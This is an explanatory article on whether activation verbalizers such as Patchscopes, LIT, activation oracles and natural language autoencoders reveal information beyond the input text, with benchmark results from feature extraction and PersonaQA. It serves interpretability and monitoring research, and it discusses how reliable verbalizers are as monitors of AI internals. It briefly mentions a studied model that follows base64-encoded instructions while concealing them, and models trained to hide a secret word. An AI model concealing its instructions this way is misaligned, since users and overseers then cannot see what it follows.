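# Choosing tasks to test whether model verbalizations reveal more than the input

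## What verbalizations are and what "beyond the input" means

Activation verbalization methods describe a language model's internal state in ordinary words. A language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of several thousand numbers for that token, called an activation. Activations determine what the model writes, but a person can learn almost nothing by looking at the numbers. Verbalization methods therefore give the activations to a language model, the verbalizer, which describes them or answers questions about them. The model that produced the activations is called the target model, and the verbalizer often starts out as a copy of it.

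Researchers want such descriptions because a model may have a goal, a suspicion or a half-finished calculation that never appears in its output. A correct description is weak evidence that a verbalizer has found any of these, since the verbalizer could often have produced the same words from the text the target was reading. In their survey of research on model internals, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that recent studies found this shortcut to be common and severe in existing verbalizers.

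*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the target model processes a text that mentions a woman called Alice. A researcher passes the resulting activations to a verbalizer and asks which country Alice comes from. The verbalizer gives the right country, and the researcher has to work out where the answer came from.

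### How the methods work

The simplest methods involve no training. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) run the target on one text and copy the activation of a single token at a single layer. They then start a second run on a different prompt that contains a slot. When this run reaches a chosen layer, they overwrite the activation at the slot with the copied one and let the computation continue. For Alice, the researcher would copy the activation at the end of her name and paste it over the X in "The country X comes from is". The text generated after the prompt is the verbalization. The second prompt doesn't include the original text, so only the copied activation can carry information from it. However, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues note, the layers after the paste can add information of their own, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the copied activation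 held all the information in it.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed nearly the same idea at the same time in *SelfIE*. Their prompt contains placeholder tokens, which the activation replaces, followed by a request to repeat or summarize the message. They noticed that the model tends to keep writing. For example, an activation for Mount Everest might yield "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", where everything after the name could come from the model continuing its own sentence. So they score each word by its probability with the activation in place minus its probability without it, given the same preceding words. A high score means that the word depends on the activation, but this doesn't settle Alice's case. If the verbalizer answers with the country straight away, the score is high whether the activation supplied the country or only the name.

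A pasted activation can also push the receiving model into states unlike any it met in training, and Barez and colleagues warn that this distorts or loses part of the content. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) address this by fine-tuning the verbalizer on triples of activations, a question and an answer, a method they call Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). To make a triple, they give the target model a known instruction, such as to put a touch of triumphant hubris into its next reply, and store the activations. The question is how the assistant will write, and the answer describes a tone of self-assured victory. A commercial language model writes the instructions, questions and answers. LIT passes the verbalizer the activations of every token at one layer, while Patchscopes passes a single token's, so a LIT verbalizer receives far more of the original text.

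Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training. An activation oracle is a verbalizer fine-tuned on varied tasks to answer free questions about activations. Its prompt holds the number of the layer that the activations came from, a row of placeholders (one per activation) and the question. At layer 1 the method adds each target activation *v* to the placeholder's own activation *h*, after scaling *v* to the same length:

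*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. Some are Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions. Others are yes-or-no questions made from seven classification tasks, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens just before or just after the passage that produced the activations, which requires no labels and so works with any text. All the training activations come from the original target model. Karvonen and colleagues then apply the oracle to fine-tuned copies of that model, whose added facts and habits appear nowhere in the prompt. This differs greatly from the training tasks, where the answer usually follows from the text.

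Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need questions or labeled answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version in which a verbalizer writes a description *z* of an activation *h*, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild *h* from *z* alone. Training reduces the average squared error ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖², where AR(*z*) is the rebuilt vector. Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense, so both models first learn from summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text up to the token in question. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer more when the reconstruction is more accurate. The reconstruction accounts for 30 to 40% of the variance in activations after the models learn from the summaries and 60 to 80% at the end of training.

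The method is attractive because nobody has to know beforehand what an activation encodes, but the training never checks any individual claim in a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions that had the right theme but false details, such as one that named a particular king when the text mentioned only the dynasty. An NLA description of the activation at Alice's name might include the claim that she is French because the target links her with France, or because a nationality fits the kind of sentence being described.

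In a self-report, by contrast, a researcher asks the target itself about its state or behavior, and no second model reads its activations. Barez and colleagues discuss self-reports and verbalizers together under the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model used to interpret itself can reach internal variables that outsiders cannot reliably recover from its behavior. Some of their evidence comes from self-reports. Models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have steered into their activations by adding a vector that represents it. Other evidence comes from verbalizers, which usually work better when they start as copies of the target than when they start from another model. But success at one does not guarantee success at the other, since a verbalizer might read Alice's country out of a model that cannot report anything true about its own workings.

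### Three sources of a right answer

Suppose first that the text says Alice grew up in Lyon. The activations preserve much of the wording, and a verbalizer that recovers "Lyon" can answer "France" when asked for the country. Reconstructing the nearby text from activations and reasoning from it is called text inversion. The researcher already had the text, so they learn only that the activations encode it.

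Now suppose the text gives only a full name, and this Alice is a well-known athlete. The verbalizer recovers the name and supplies the country from its own training, which it could do even if the target had never learned where she comes from. If Alice is unknown, the verbalizer can still guess, because many names are more common in some countries than in others.

The third source is the target's internal state. Here Alice is an invented person, and researchers have trained the target, but not the verbalizer, on a biography that places her in France. Li and colleagues built a set of such people, PersonaQA, for this purpose. If the verbalizer names the right country more often than it could by guessing from names, the activations have passed on something the target learned.

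Removing the activations to see whether the verbalizer fails does not separate these cases. The verbalizer fails with the athlete too, because without activations it no longer has her name. Replacing the activations with the text itself is more informative. This gives the input-only baseline, which is the score of a reader that gets the text and the question but no activations. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the question. Verbalizers that take a question combine reading the activation with answering, which makes it hard to distinguish what the activation encodes from information the verbalizer already had.

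A single answer can also combine sources. In a post on activation oracles, Anthropic described a target that has represented several details about a user without inferring from them that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics might make that inference itself. The same could happen with Alice. Every clue would come from the target's activations and the answer would be true, but the target would not have represented her as Irish.

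A probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from activations, avoids some of this. A linear probe computes *Wh* + *b* and chooses the label with the highest score. Probes have no store of facts about athletes, so they cannot recall a country. But they need labeled examples and a fixed list of possible answers, and a powerful enough probe can fit noise. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend a control task, in which researchers assign labels at random, train a second probe on them and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. Any remaining accuracy shows that the property is decodable from the activations. Testing whether the target uses the property requires interventions on the activations. A probe also doesn't rule out the first source, since it may be picking up a word in the text that goes with the label.

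### Why "beyond the input" needs care

A model's activations follow deterministically from its weights (the numbers fixed by training), the input text and the computation (Denamganaï, 2026, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*). Anyone with the text, the weights and enough computing power could reproduce every activation exactly, so an activation holds nothing beyond the text and the weights taken together. Anything it holds beyond the text alone must come from the weights: facts the model has learned, dispositions that training gave it, and intermediate results of applying the weights to the text.

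An experiment in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) isolates the contribution of the weights. It uses three fine-tuned copies of the same base model, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. All three receive the same user message in the same chat format, but an NLA verbalizer trained on the original model, and left unchanged, produces a different answer for each. Text inversion cannot explain the differences, because the input text is the same for all three models.

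Denamganaï gives the idea a general form. Take any monitor, and let *X* be whatever it reads: a transcript, one activation, several. Consider every run of a model, with any weights and any input, that would have given the monitor the same observation *x*. The claims that are true of all those runs are the claims that the observation settles:

*A*<sub>X</sub>(*x*) = ⋂ { *A*(*π*′) : *X*(*π*′) = *x* }

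Here *π*′ ranges over runs, and *A*(*π*′) is the set of claims true of run *π*′. Some runs with the transcript about Alice come from models that learned she is French, and others come from models that learned she is Peruvian, so the transcript doesn't determine which country the target links with her. The activation does if that exact vector arises only in runs where the link is to France. A monitor with both the transcript and activations can therefore beat a transcript reader only on claims that the transcript leaves open. A monitor with activations alone may do worse on the other claims, because an activation need not keep every detail of the text.

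This reasoning assumes that readers draw every conclusion their evidence allows, which real readers don't do. One of the models that Karvonen and colleagues examined receives extra instructions in base64, a code that writes text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, and follows them without revealing them. A reader that can decode base64 can learn the instructions from the prompt alone. A reader that can't may still find them in the target's activations, because the target has already decoded them. The same applies to long calculations and chains of clues. In these cases the activations add nothing to what the text implies, but a reader can learn much from them that it could not have worked out from the text.

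### Three definitions of privileged information

Whether such a saving of labor counts depends on the definition of privileged information. Li and colleagues call information privileged when it can be obtained by inspecting internal states but not through black-box access, such as prompting. Taken literally, this is a demanding definition, because a target that has learned Alice's biography will often name her country when asked, and then the country is not privileged. Li and colleagues' test with invented people fits a looser reading, on which privileged information is available from a model's internal state but not to an outside reader of its input and visible output. Alice's country qualifies on that reading as long as neither the text nor the reply reveals it. The stricter reading fits models trained to conceal something. On both readings, a country that the target inferred from clues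 in the text is not privileged, because the text contained it.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) requires introspection to be a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than any process that uses as much computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. In the paper's example, an experimenter takes a sleeper's temperature, and the sleeper wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. This isn't introspection, because anyone in the room could have read the thermometer equally well. A target that has worked out Alice's country fails Li and colleagues' test but could pass this one, if it can report the country more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation. Conversely, a fact stored only in the weights fails if an outside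 procedure can recover it just as well with little computation.

Strictly speaking, a verbalizer is itself a third party, so this definition needs some adjustment to apply here. The natural version compares the verbalizer with a text reader given the same amount of compute. Anthropic points out that answering one question with an activation oracle takes several passes through a large model, more than it took to produce the activation.

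Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that privileged access is necessary for introspection but deny that it is sufficient, because a language model computes every answer from its hidden states. A model that classifies a review as positive reads out its own representation of sentiment, and no one calls that introspection. They therefore add a second condition, second-order computation, which requires the report to come from a representation about another representation. "Alice is from France" does not meet this condition, even if the fact is stored deep in the weights. "My answer about Alice was a guess" might, but its accuracy alone would not show that it did. Singh and colleagues observe that a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector grows too long could be right every time without monitoring its activations as activations.

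The second condition matters little for verbalizers, since another model does the describing. A verbalizer could convey privileged information, in Li and colleagues' sense, from a target model that cannot introspect at all. The condition does matter for self-reports, where no accuracy score can show that a model meets it without evidence about the model's internal organization.

### The basic measurement

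Most tests come down to one subtraction:

gain = accuracy with activations − accuracy of a text reader

Both readers get the same questions. If a verbalizer names the right country for 60 of 100 people and the text reader does so for 20, the gain is 40 points. A reported gain always depends on which model reads the text. If a stronger text reader also gets 60, the gain is zero, even though the verbalizer and the target haven't changed.

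Researchers have chosen very different input-only readers for comparison. Li and colleagues use the model from which they built the verbalizer, so that the reader and the verbalizer have the same general knowledge. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4 read the dialogue. Singh and colleagues train linear classifiers on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer has processed them. If a reader this simple matches the method under test, the task does not require internal access, but if it fails, a better reader might still have succeeded. A large gain over a strong text reader is much stronger evidence that the method reveals more than the input. For self-reports, the corresponding control is a cross-model comparison, which checks whether a model describes itself better than a different model can from the same evidence.

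Li and colleagues count an answer as correct if it appears within the first 20 tokens, which penalizes an ordinary chat model that opens with a long preamble and favors a verbalizer trained to answer briefly. Part of the verbalizer's gain can therefore come from its shorter answers. A score difference of zero can also mislead, because a verbalizer without the text may lose points on details missing from the activations and gain as many from facts stored in the target's weights. Denamganaï's argument suggests a cleaner comparison, between a reader given both text and activations and the same reader given only the text.

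Some tests produce scores instead of answers, such as a number for how strongly an activation suggests that Alice is French. The usual measure for these tests is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a useless score, and it doesn't require choosing a threshold for "yes". Denamganaï used a version of it to test the descriptions from one NLA. The reconstructor turned each candidate description back into a vector, and the score was that vector's similarity to the real activation. True descriptions scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, giving an AUC of 1. When the alternatives instead changed a single claim in the true description, the AUC was 0.602, with a standard error of 0.067 over 35 conversations. The score therefore separated descriptions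 of different conversations perfectly but barely favored a true claim over a false one. Denamganaï averaged within conversations, which amounts to giving a monitor a new threshold for each conversation. A deployed monitor has one threshold for all conversations and could do worse.

Much of the evidence on these matters comes from question answering. As a format, this only means that the verbalizer receives a question and returns an answer, as with "What is the secret word?" or "What tone will the assistant take?" Question answering about world facts is narrower. Its items are triples such as United States, currency, dollar, and any model with general knowledge can supply the third term from the first two. Rephrasing these items as fill-in-the-blank sentences or requests for a description doesn't fix this weakness, because general knowledge is still enough to answer them. Even a verbalizer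 that receives no question, such as an NLA, can produce a description that only covers the input. The question "Which country does Alice come from?" tests general knowledge if Alice is famous, but it tests access to the target if Alice is invented and only the target has seen her biography.

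## Question-answering benchmarks that the input text alone can solve

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested Patchscopes on feature extraction, a task that asks about world facts, and Pan and colleagues later tested LIT on some of the same questions. Each item comes from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) and consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "United States", "currency" and "dollar". The verbalizer has to supply the object.

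### One item, step by step

The target model reads a snippet of ordinary text that mentions the subject. In one item from Li and colleagues, the snippet is "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin,". The researcher stores the activations from one layer and gives them to the verbalizer with a prompt that expresses the relation, here "The official currency of x". The answer counts as correct if the object appears in the verbalizer's first 20 tokens, regardless of capitalization.

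Given the activations for the coin snippet, LIT answered that the official currency of New Zealand is the New Zealand fifty-cent coin. The correct answer is the dollar, but the response shows that LIT had recovered most of the snippet. When the prompt asked for the monetary unit instead, LIT answered with the New Zealand dollar. Patchscopes, which used a single activation, answered the original prompt with the United Arab Emirates and the dirham.

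LIT's correct answer leaves open whether "dollar" came from the target or whether LIT picked up only "New Zealand" and remembered the rest.

### Why earlier work used the task

*Linearity of Relation Decoding* first used the triples to test whether a simple linear function can turn a model's representation of a subject into the object that the model then predicts. It compared the function's output with the model's prediction rather than the correct answer, and the two matched more than 60% of the time for almost half of the relations.

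Ghandeharioun and colleagues wanted a method that, unlike probes, needed no training examples and could answer with any word. They compared Patchscopes with probes on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, using 1,453 items from 12 relations. Patchscopes did significantly better than probes on six relations and significantly worse on one. On currencies, Patchscopes scored 51% and the probe scored 18%.

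Access to the target may not explain all of that gap. A probe can name only the currencies in its training examples, and half of the relations had fewer than 40 items. The model that receives a pasted activation can already name the world's currencies. The same caution applies to LIT's average lead of 32 percentage points over linear probes in Pan and colleagues' tests.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also discarded every item for which GPT-J did not produce the object within 20 tokens of an ordinary text prompt. This makes sense for their question, since nobody can expect to extract a fact that the model doesn't encode. But GPT-J, given those text prompts, would score 100% on the remaining items by construction, so no verbalizer could beat it.

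### Answering without the activations

Li and colleagues measured how well a text reader answers questions in six of the categories: the currency of a country, the country a dish comes from, an athlete's position, an athlete's sport, the company behind a product and the constellation that contains a star. They used two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, each as both target and verbalizer. The text reader was the same model without verbalization training, and it received the snippet followed by the prompt. In the currency example, it could see the words "New Zealand" and only had to recall the country's currency.

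Neither LIT nor Patchscopes had a higher average accuracy over the six categories than the text reader, which had no activations from the target. On Llama, the averages were 0.64 for LIT, 0.38 for Patchscopes and 0.64 for the text reader. On Ministral, they were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68.

Li and colleagues point to similar failures in older language and vision benchmarks, where models could answer questions about a passage or picture without being given it.

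Patchscopes has a low average even though the scoring favors it. Li and colleagues paste each activation into every layer of the verbalizer in turn and count the item as correct if any output contains the answer. Llama has 32 layers, so Patchscopes gets 32 attempts where the text reader gets one. Its score is also unstable. When Li and colleagues ran the same computations one after another instead of in parallel on separate processors, the Llama average rose from 0.38 to 0.49. This is still well below 0.64, but a difference of a few points between Patchscopes and another method means little if this change alone can move the score by 11 points.

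LIT and the text reader tied on average on Llama, but their scores differed by category. LIT scored significantly higher on athletes' positions (0.66 against 0.59) and sports (0.84 against 0.76), and significantly lower on dishes (0.45 against 0.58). The average weights each category equally, although 36 items are about dishes and 2,432 are about athletes. If every item counted equally, LIT would lead on Llama, with about 0.71 against 0.66, but the text reader would still lead on Ministral, with 0.69 against 0.66.

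LIT's lead on athletes is weak evidence of privileged information. The 20-token limit favors LIT's short answers, and the lead did not replicate on the other model, Ministral, where LIT was two points ahead on positions and five points behind on sports.

### Verbalizers from another model family

If a verbalizer needs only the subject's name and some general knowledge, one built from a different model than the one whose activations it reads should do about as well as one built from the same model. Li and colleagues tested this by using LIT to train Ministral to read Llama's activations. Accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.00 on currencies and from 0.84 to 0.20 on sports, and no other category was above 0.08. The answers were fluent but had little to do with the text. A snippet about paella and the Balearic Islands produced "Japan", and one about a battalion in Vietnam produced a remark about a new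 species of butterfly from Australia.

Llama and Ministral represent the same content with different vectors, so Li and colleagues trained a linear map to translate Llama's activations into Ministral's for Patchscopes. With a single pair of layers, Patchscopes scored between 0.00 and 0.14 across the two models, but it scored only 0.04 to 0.22 in the same setting within Llama itself.

The collapse is better evidence about translation between models than about sources of knowledge. Ministral knows what the currency of New Zealand is, so it must have failed to recover the subject. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have been inadequate. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) supports this explanation. It uses a trained adapter to convert an activation from the target model into a series of vectors that the verbalizer can process like words. With activations from Llama 3.1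 8B, a verbalizer built from Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from another family, scored 0.27 for word overlap with the reference answers, compared with 0.29 for one built from Llama.

Success across families would not demonstrate privileged access either, because the verbalizer may only be good at text inversion. The adapter is first trained to reconstruct the input text from the activation, then to answer questions about what that text contains.

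### Answering from rebuilt text

Li and colleagues next tested whether text inversion could account for the scores. They trained a separate model, an inverter, to reproduce the input word for word from activations at layer 15. They trained it on 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text, without using any of the feature-extraction items. A text reader then answered the questions from the rebuilt text alone. For single activations, they adapted a method from *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), which reconstructs passages from the vectors that search engines use to compare documents.

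The quality of the rebuilt text depends heavily on how many activations the inverter gets. With the activations of every token, as in LIT, the rebuilt snippets were almost identical to the originals and scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. With only the last token's activation, as in Patchscopes, the best inverter for Llama scored 13. It kept the form of the snippet but often changed the details. For example, it changed the stadium a team moved to in 2005 from Pizza Hut Park to the Emirates Stadium, and a film's release date from May 2 to September 23.

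The third route to an answer about the coin therefore depends on how many activations the inverter receives. From all of them, it would probably return the snippet about the New Zealand coin nearly unchanged, giving the text reader almost the same text as before. From one activation, it might return a coin from another country. The answer would still contain "dollar" if that country were Australia, but not if it were Norway. A reader can therefore get some items right from a text whose key words are wrong, and Li and colleagues found that poor reconstructions were often good enough to answer the questions.

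The table compares these routes for Llama. In the last two columns, the reader is the ordinary instruction-tuned model.

| Category | Items | LIT, average of layers 1–15 | LIT, layer 15 | Original text | Text rebuilt from all activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country of a dish | 36 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
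| Athlete's sport | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 864 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 176 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average of categories | | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The reader's scores on the original and the rebuilt snippets never differ by more than a point. Li and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that, when both methods use only layer 15, "inversion always outperforms activation verbalization". At that layer, LIT leads by 10 points on athletes' positions and by 7 on their sports. On Ministral it leads by 5 points on positions and by 2 on dishes, though 2 points on 36 dishes is less than one item.

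Li and colleagues also tested a text reader fine-tuned on Pan and colleagues' questions, with text in place of activations. On athletes, it did worse than the ordinary reader, scoring 0.52 on positions and 0.39 on sports. The training might have closed the gap with LIT if the ordinary reader's only problem were long-winded answers, so LIT's lead on athletes still has no clear explanation.

The comparison is more mixed with single activations. An ordinary reader of the rebuilt text scored 0.44 on currencies, against 0.31 for Patchscopes, but only 0.49 on sports, against 0.73. Those Patchscopes scores are based on 32 attempts per item. When Li and colleagues allowed one attempt from layer 15, Patchscopes scored between 0.06 and 0.16, and the reader of the rebuilt text scored higher in every category except constellations, where it scored 0.05 and Patchscopes 0.06.

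This control could fail if the rebuilt text contains something that the target had worked out and the original text did not mention, because the reader would then be using the target's knowledge. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely because the inverter learned to reproduce the text exactly. Their argument is convincing for the full set of activations, from which the inverter recovers the text almost word for word. It is weaker for a single activation, where the inverter has to fill in most of the details and might use the target's associations to do it.

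A newer experiment in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* suggests that better inverters can outperform direct verbalizers. Its inverter reconstructs a text of up to 64 tokens from one activation, and a separate model uses the reconstruction to answer questions about the original's gist and details. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, LIT scored 0.48 and an activation oracle 0.42. The inverter scored 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.61 after further training that rewarded its more useful reconstructions. An inverter built from the smaller Qwen3-4B reached 0.62. However, the model that judged the answers also supplied the rewards, so the inverter, unlike the other methods, had been trained to satisfy this judge. The questions were also about the input's content, on which text inversion would be expected to do well.

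### What a tie with the text reader shows

Li and colleagues reason that if verbalizers exploited privileged knowledge, they should beat a text reader with the same parameters. But the shared parameters are a reason to doubt that they would. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that in these models, the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The text reader gets the snippet before the question. So although the input-only baseline withholds the target's activations, the reader computes exactly the same ones for the snippet at every layer, unless its chat format places other words in front. It can then use all of them to answer the question.

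Suppose that Llama can correctly name the currencies of 82 out of 100 countries. A verbalizer that finds the currency in the target's activations can answer those 82 questions. A verbalizer that finds only the country's name can answer the same 82, because it has the same stored knowledge as the target and can supply the currency itself. The text reader can too, for the same reason. Even an item-by-item comparison wouldn't separate the three. We should expect a tie whether or not LIT reads the target's knowledge, so a tie isn't evidence either way.

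The experiment shows, as Li and colleagues state, that the task doesn't require privileged knowledge. A high score on feature extraction therefore doesn't support the claim that a verbalizer reveals more than the input. But the tie doesn't show that LIT ignores the target's associations.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that language models of this kind map different texts to different activations, and they built an algorithm that recovers the exact text. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts with the same activations. The text can therefore be recovered in principle, whatever questions a benchmark contains. Li and colleagues add that an ordinary trained model can recover it well enough to answer these questions. Text inversion could therefore explain LIT's score, but the inversion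 result has the same limit, because the same activations could hold both the words "New Zealand" and the link to the dollar.

For an ideal reader, there is even a proof that the activations cannot win. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) considers a sentence *S*, a label *T* for one of its words, and the representations that BERT, an earlier language model, computes from the sentence. It shows that

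*I*(*T*; BERT(*S*)) = *I*(*T*; *S*)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Computing a representation from a sentence cannot add information about the label, and if every sentence has its own representation, none disappears. The same reasoning covers the object of a triple as long as the target's weights stay fixed. Real readers fall short of this ideal, so activations could still help one that doesn't know the currency of New Zealand.

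Denamganaï's argument favored comparing a reader of both text and activations with a reader of the text alone, and *Conditional probing* (2021) gives a formula for this. Let *Y* be the answer, *B* the text and *φ* the activations, and let *H* be the uncertainty about the answer that remains for a reader of limited ability. The usual comparison sets one reader against another:

*H*(*Y* | *B*) − *H*(*Y* | *φ*)

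The conditional version is:

*H*(*Y* | *B*) − *H*(*Y* | *B*, *φ*)

McNemar's test, which Li and colleagues use for statistical significance, doesn't reveal when gains and losses cancel out in the usual difference. It compares how often each method wins on the items where the two disagree, so ten wins on each side look like no difference. The conditional measure would detect the ten new answers.

When the text reader is a copy of the target, though, even the conditional measure should be near zero on feature extraction, because the reader has already computed *φ* itself. A better statistic can't fix this. The task has to depend on information that the target has and the reader lacks, such as facts about the invented people in PersonaQA. Li and colleagues also suggest collecting inputs on which two existing models give different answers. If the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives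 the other model's activations, it is probably using information about that model.

### What the task can still measure

Feature extraction can still show whether information about the input survives in the activations and whether a verbalizer uses it. For constellations on Ministral, Li and colleagues found that the text reader scored 0.67 both on the original snippets and on those rebuilt from activations, while LIT scored 0.39. The activations had therefore kept enough of the text, and the loss must have occurred in LIT. The fine-tuning questions explain only a small part of this loss, since a text reader fine-tuned on them still scored 0.60 on the rebuilt snippets.

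The task can also help locate information within the model. With one activation from Llama's layer 7, a reader of the rebuilt text named the right country for 7% of dishes and the right sport for 40% of athletes. At layer 15, the figures varied by inverter but were at least 22% and 47%. This fits the idea that the last token's activation contains more information about the preceding text in later layers, though two layers are too few to show where this peaks. The results were almost the same for both layers when the activations of all tokens were used.

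A similar measurement by Ghandeharioun and colleagues is harder to interpret. Patchscopes beat the probe in early layers and did worse mainly in late ones. The researchers think that late activations shift toward predicting the next word, which makes a subject's attributes harder to extract. But the score would fall in the same way if the subject's name became harder to extract, so this task can't distinguish between the two explanations.

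When the survival of input information is itself the question, researchers can measure it without any facts about currencies. Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, start from an activation *ẑ* and generate other inputs *x* whose activations *z*(*x*) lie close to it. The probability of each input falls with its distance *d* from the original activation:

*P*(*x*; *ẑ*) ∝ *k*(*d*(*z*(*x*), *ẑ*))

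where *k* is a function that shrinks as the distance grows. If "John is a doctor" has close neighbors such as "Mary is a doctor" but not "John hates apples", the activation probably encodes the occupation and not the name. Luo and colleagues then turn this guess into a number. They define a function *f* that extracts the feature from a text, here the occupation, and calculate how often a generated input has the same value of *f* as the original. In GPT-2, an early language model, they applied this to sentences in which the model has to keep track of who receives something. Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, preserved the relevant name much more consistently than others.

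This is consistent with the proof that different texts always have different activations. Exact activations identify the whole text, but two texts' activations can differ so little that later layers treat them alike. Luo and colleagues' result depends on how close they require a neighbor to be.

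## Questions about knowledge that only the target model has

Feature extraction produces ties because the target and the verbalizer have the same knowledge about currencies. Li and colleagues built PersonaQA to remove this overlap. Its questions are about invented people, and only the target was trained on their biographies.

### How PersonaQA works

The set contains 72 people, each with a name and six attributes: a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. The commercial language models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, producing about 36,000 training texts that averaged 375 tokens. Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models to predict these texts token by token. One target started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no instruction tuning, and another from Ministral 8B.

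During the test, the target reads only "My name is x", with a person's name in place of x. This sentence doesn't appear in the biographies or interviews and mentions none of the attributes. The verbalizer receives the target's activations and a prompt such as "The favorite food of x". The text reader receives the sentence and the same prompt. As in feature extraction, the verbalizers are Patchscopes and LIT, and answers are limited to 20 tokens.

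The set has three versions because some attributes can be guessed even from an invented person's name. In the original version, the attributes fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, likes biryani and plays cricket, and a verbalizer that recovers his name could guess much of this. PersonaQA-Shuffled keeps the names but redistributes the attributes, so that Mohammad Aziz comes from France, likes Argentine barbecue and skis. The name no longer helps, but a verbalizer can still get some answers right by naming popular sports or games. PersonaQA-Fantasy invents the attributes as well as the names. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria, plays zephyrball and listens to melodic fusion, and no model could guess any of this without having seen the texts.

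### Accuracy in the three versions

The table gives the results for Llama. The last column shows how well the Fantasy target recalled its own facts when completing sentences such as "x is from".

| Attribute | Text reader, original | LIT, original | Text reader, Shuffled | LIT, Shuffled | LIT, Fantasy | Fantasy target's own recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
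| Food | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Drink | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Music genre | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Sport | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Board game | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

LIT named the right country for 72% of people in the original version, 3% in Shuffled and none in Fantasy. The Fantasy target had learned its facts, since it recalled 50% to 92% of them, depending on the attribute, while an untrained Llama recalled none. The recall test counts matching tokens, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with LIT's.

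In the original version, LIT beat the text reader by 36 points on countries, which would look like privileged information without the Shuffled version. The gap was even larger on Ministral, at 97 points. LIT scored 1.00 on countries in the original version and the text reader scored 0.03, but LIT scored only 0.01 in Shuffled. The Ministral text reader had mostly refused to answer or used up its 20 tokens on chat, while LIT named a country that fits the name. Li and colleagues conclude that a comparison with a text reader may not be enough to show that a verbalizer reads knowledge from activations.

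LIT may have scored zeros in Fantasy because it found nothing in the activations, or because it could not produce "Veloria", a word it had never seen. The target learned to represent Veloria during fine-tuning, but nothing in LIT's training connected that representation with the word. Karvonen and colleagues later used only Shuffled in their own PersonaQA test, partly because its answers are words that ordinary models already know.

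The target could also cause a low score in either version. The recall test prompts it for a fact, but "My name is x" doesn't. A model could store someone's favorite drink in its weights and retrieve it only when the text calls for it. In that case, the activations for "My name is x" wouldn't contain the drink, and even a perfect verbalizer would fail. PersonaQA therefore tests at once both whether the target retrieves the facts when it reads a name and whether the verbalizer can put them into words.

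### Answers that fit the name

Li and colleagues also examined LIT's wrong answers about the Shuffled people. They took activations from the target trained on Shuffled and scored LIT's answers against the attributes from the original version, which this target had never learned. On countries, LIT scored 0.94 against the original labels and 0.03 against the shuffled ones. On music genres it scored 0.49 against 0.06, and on board games 0.42 against 0.01. For someone like Mohammad Aziz, LIT nearly always answered "Pakistan", although the target's training texts had placed him in France.

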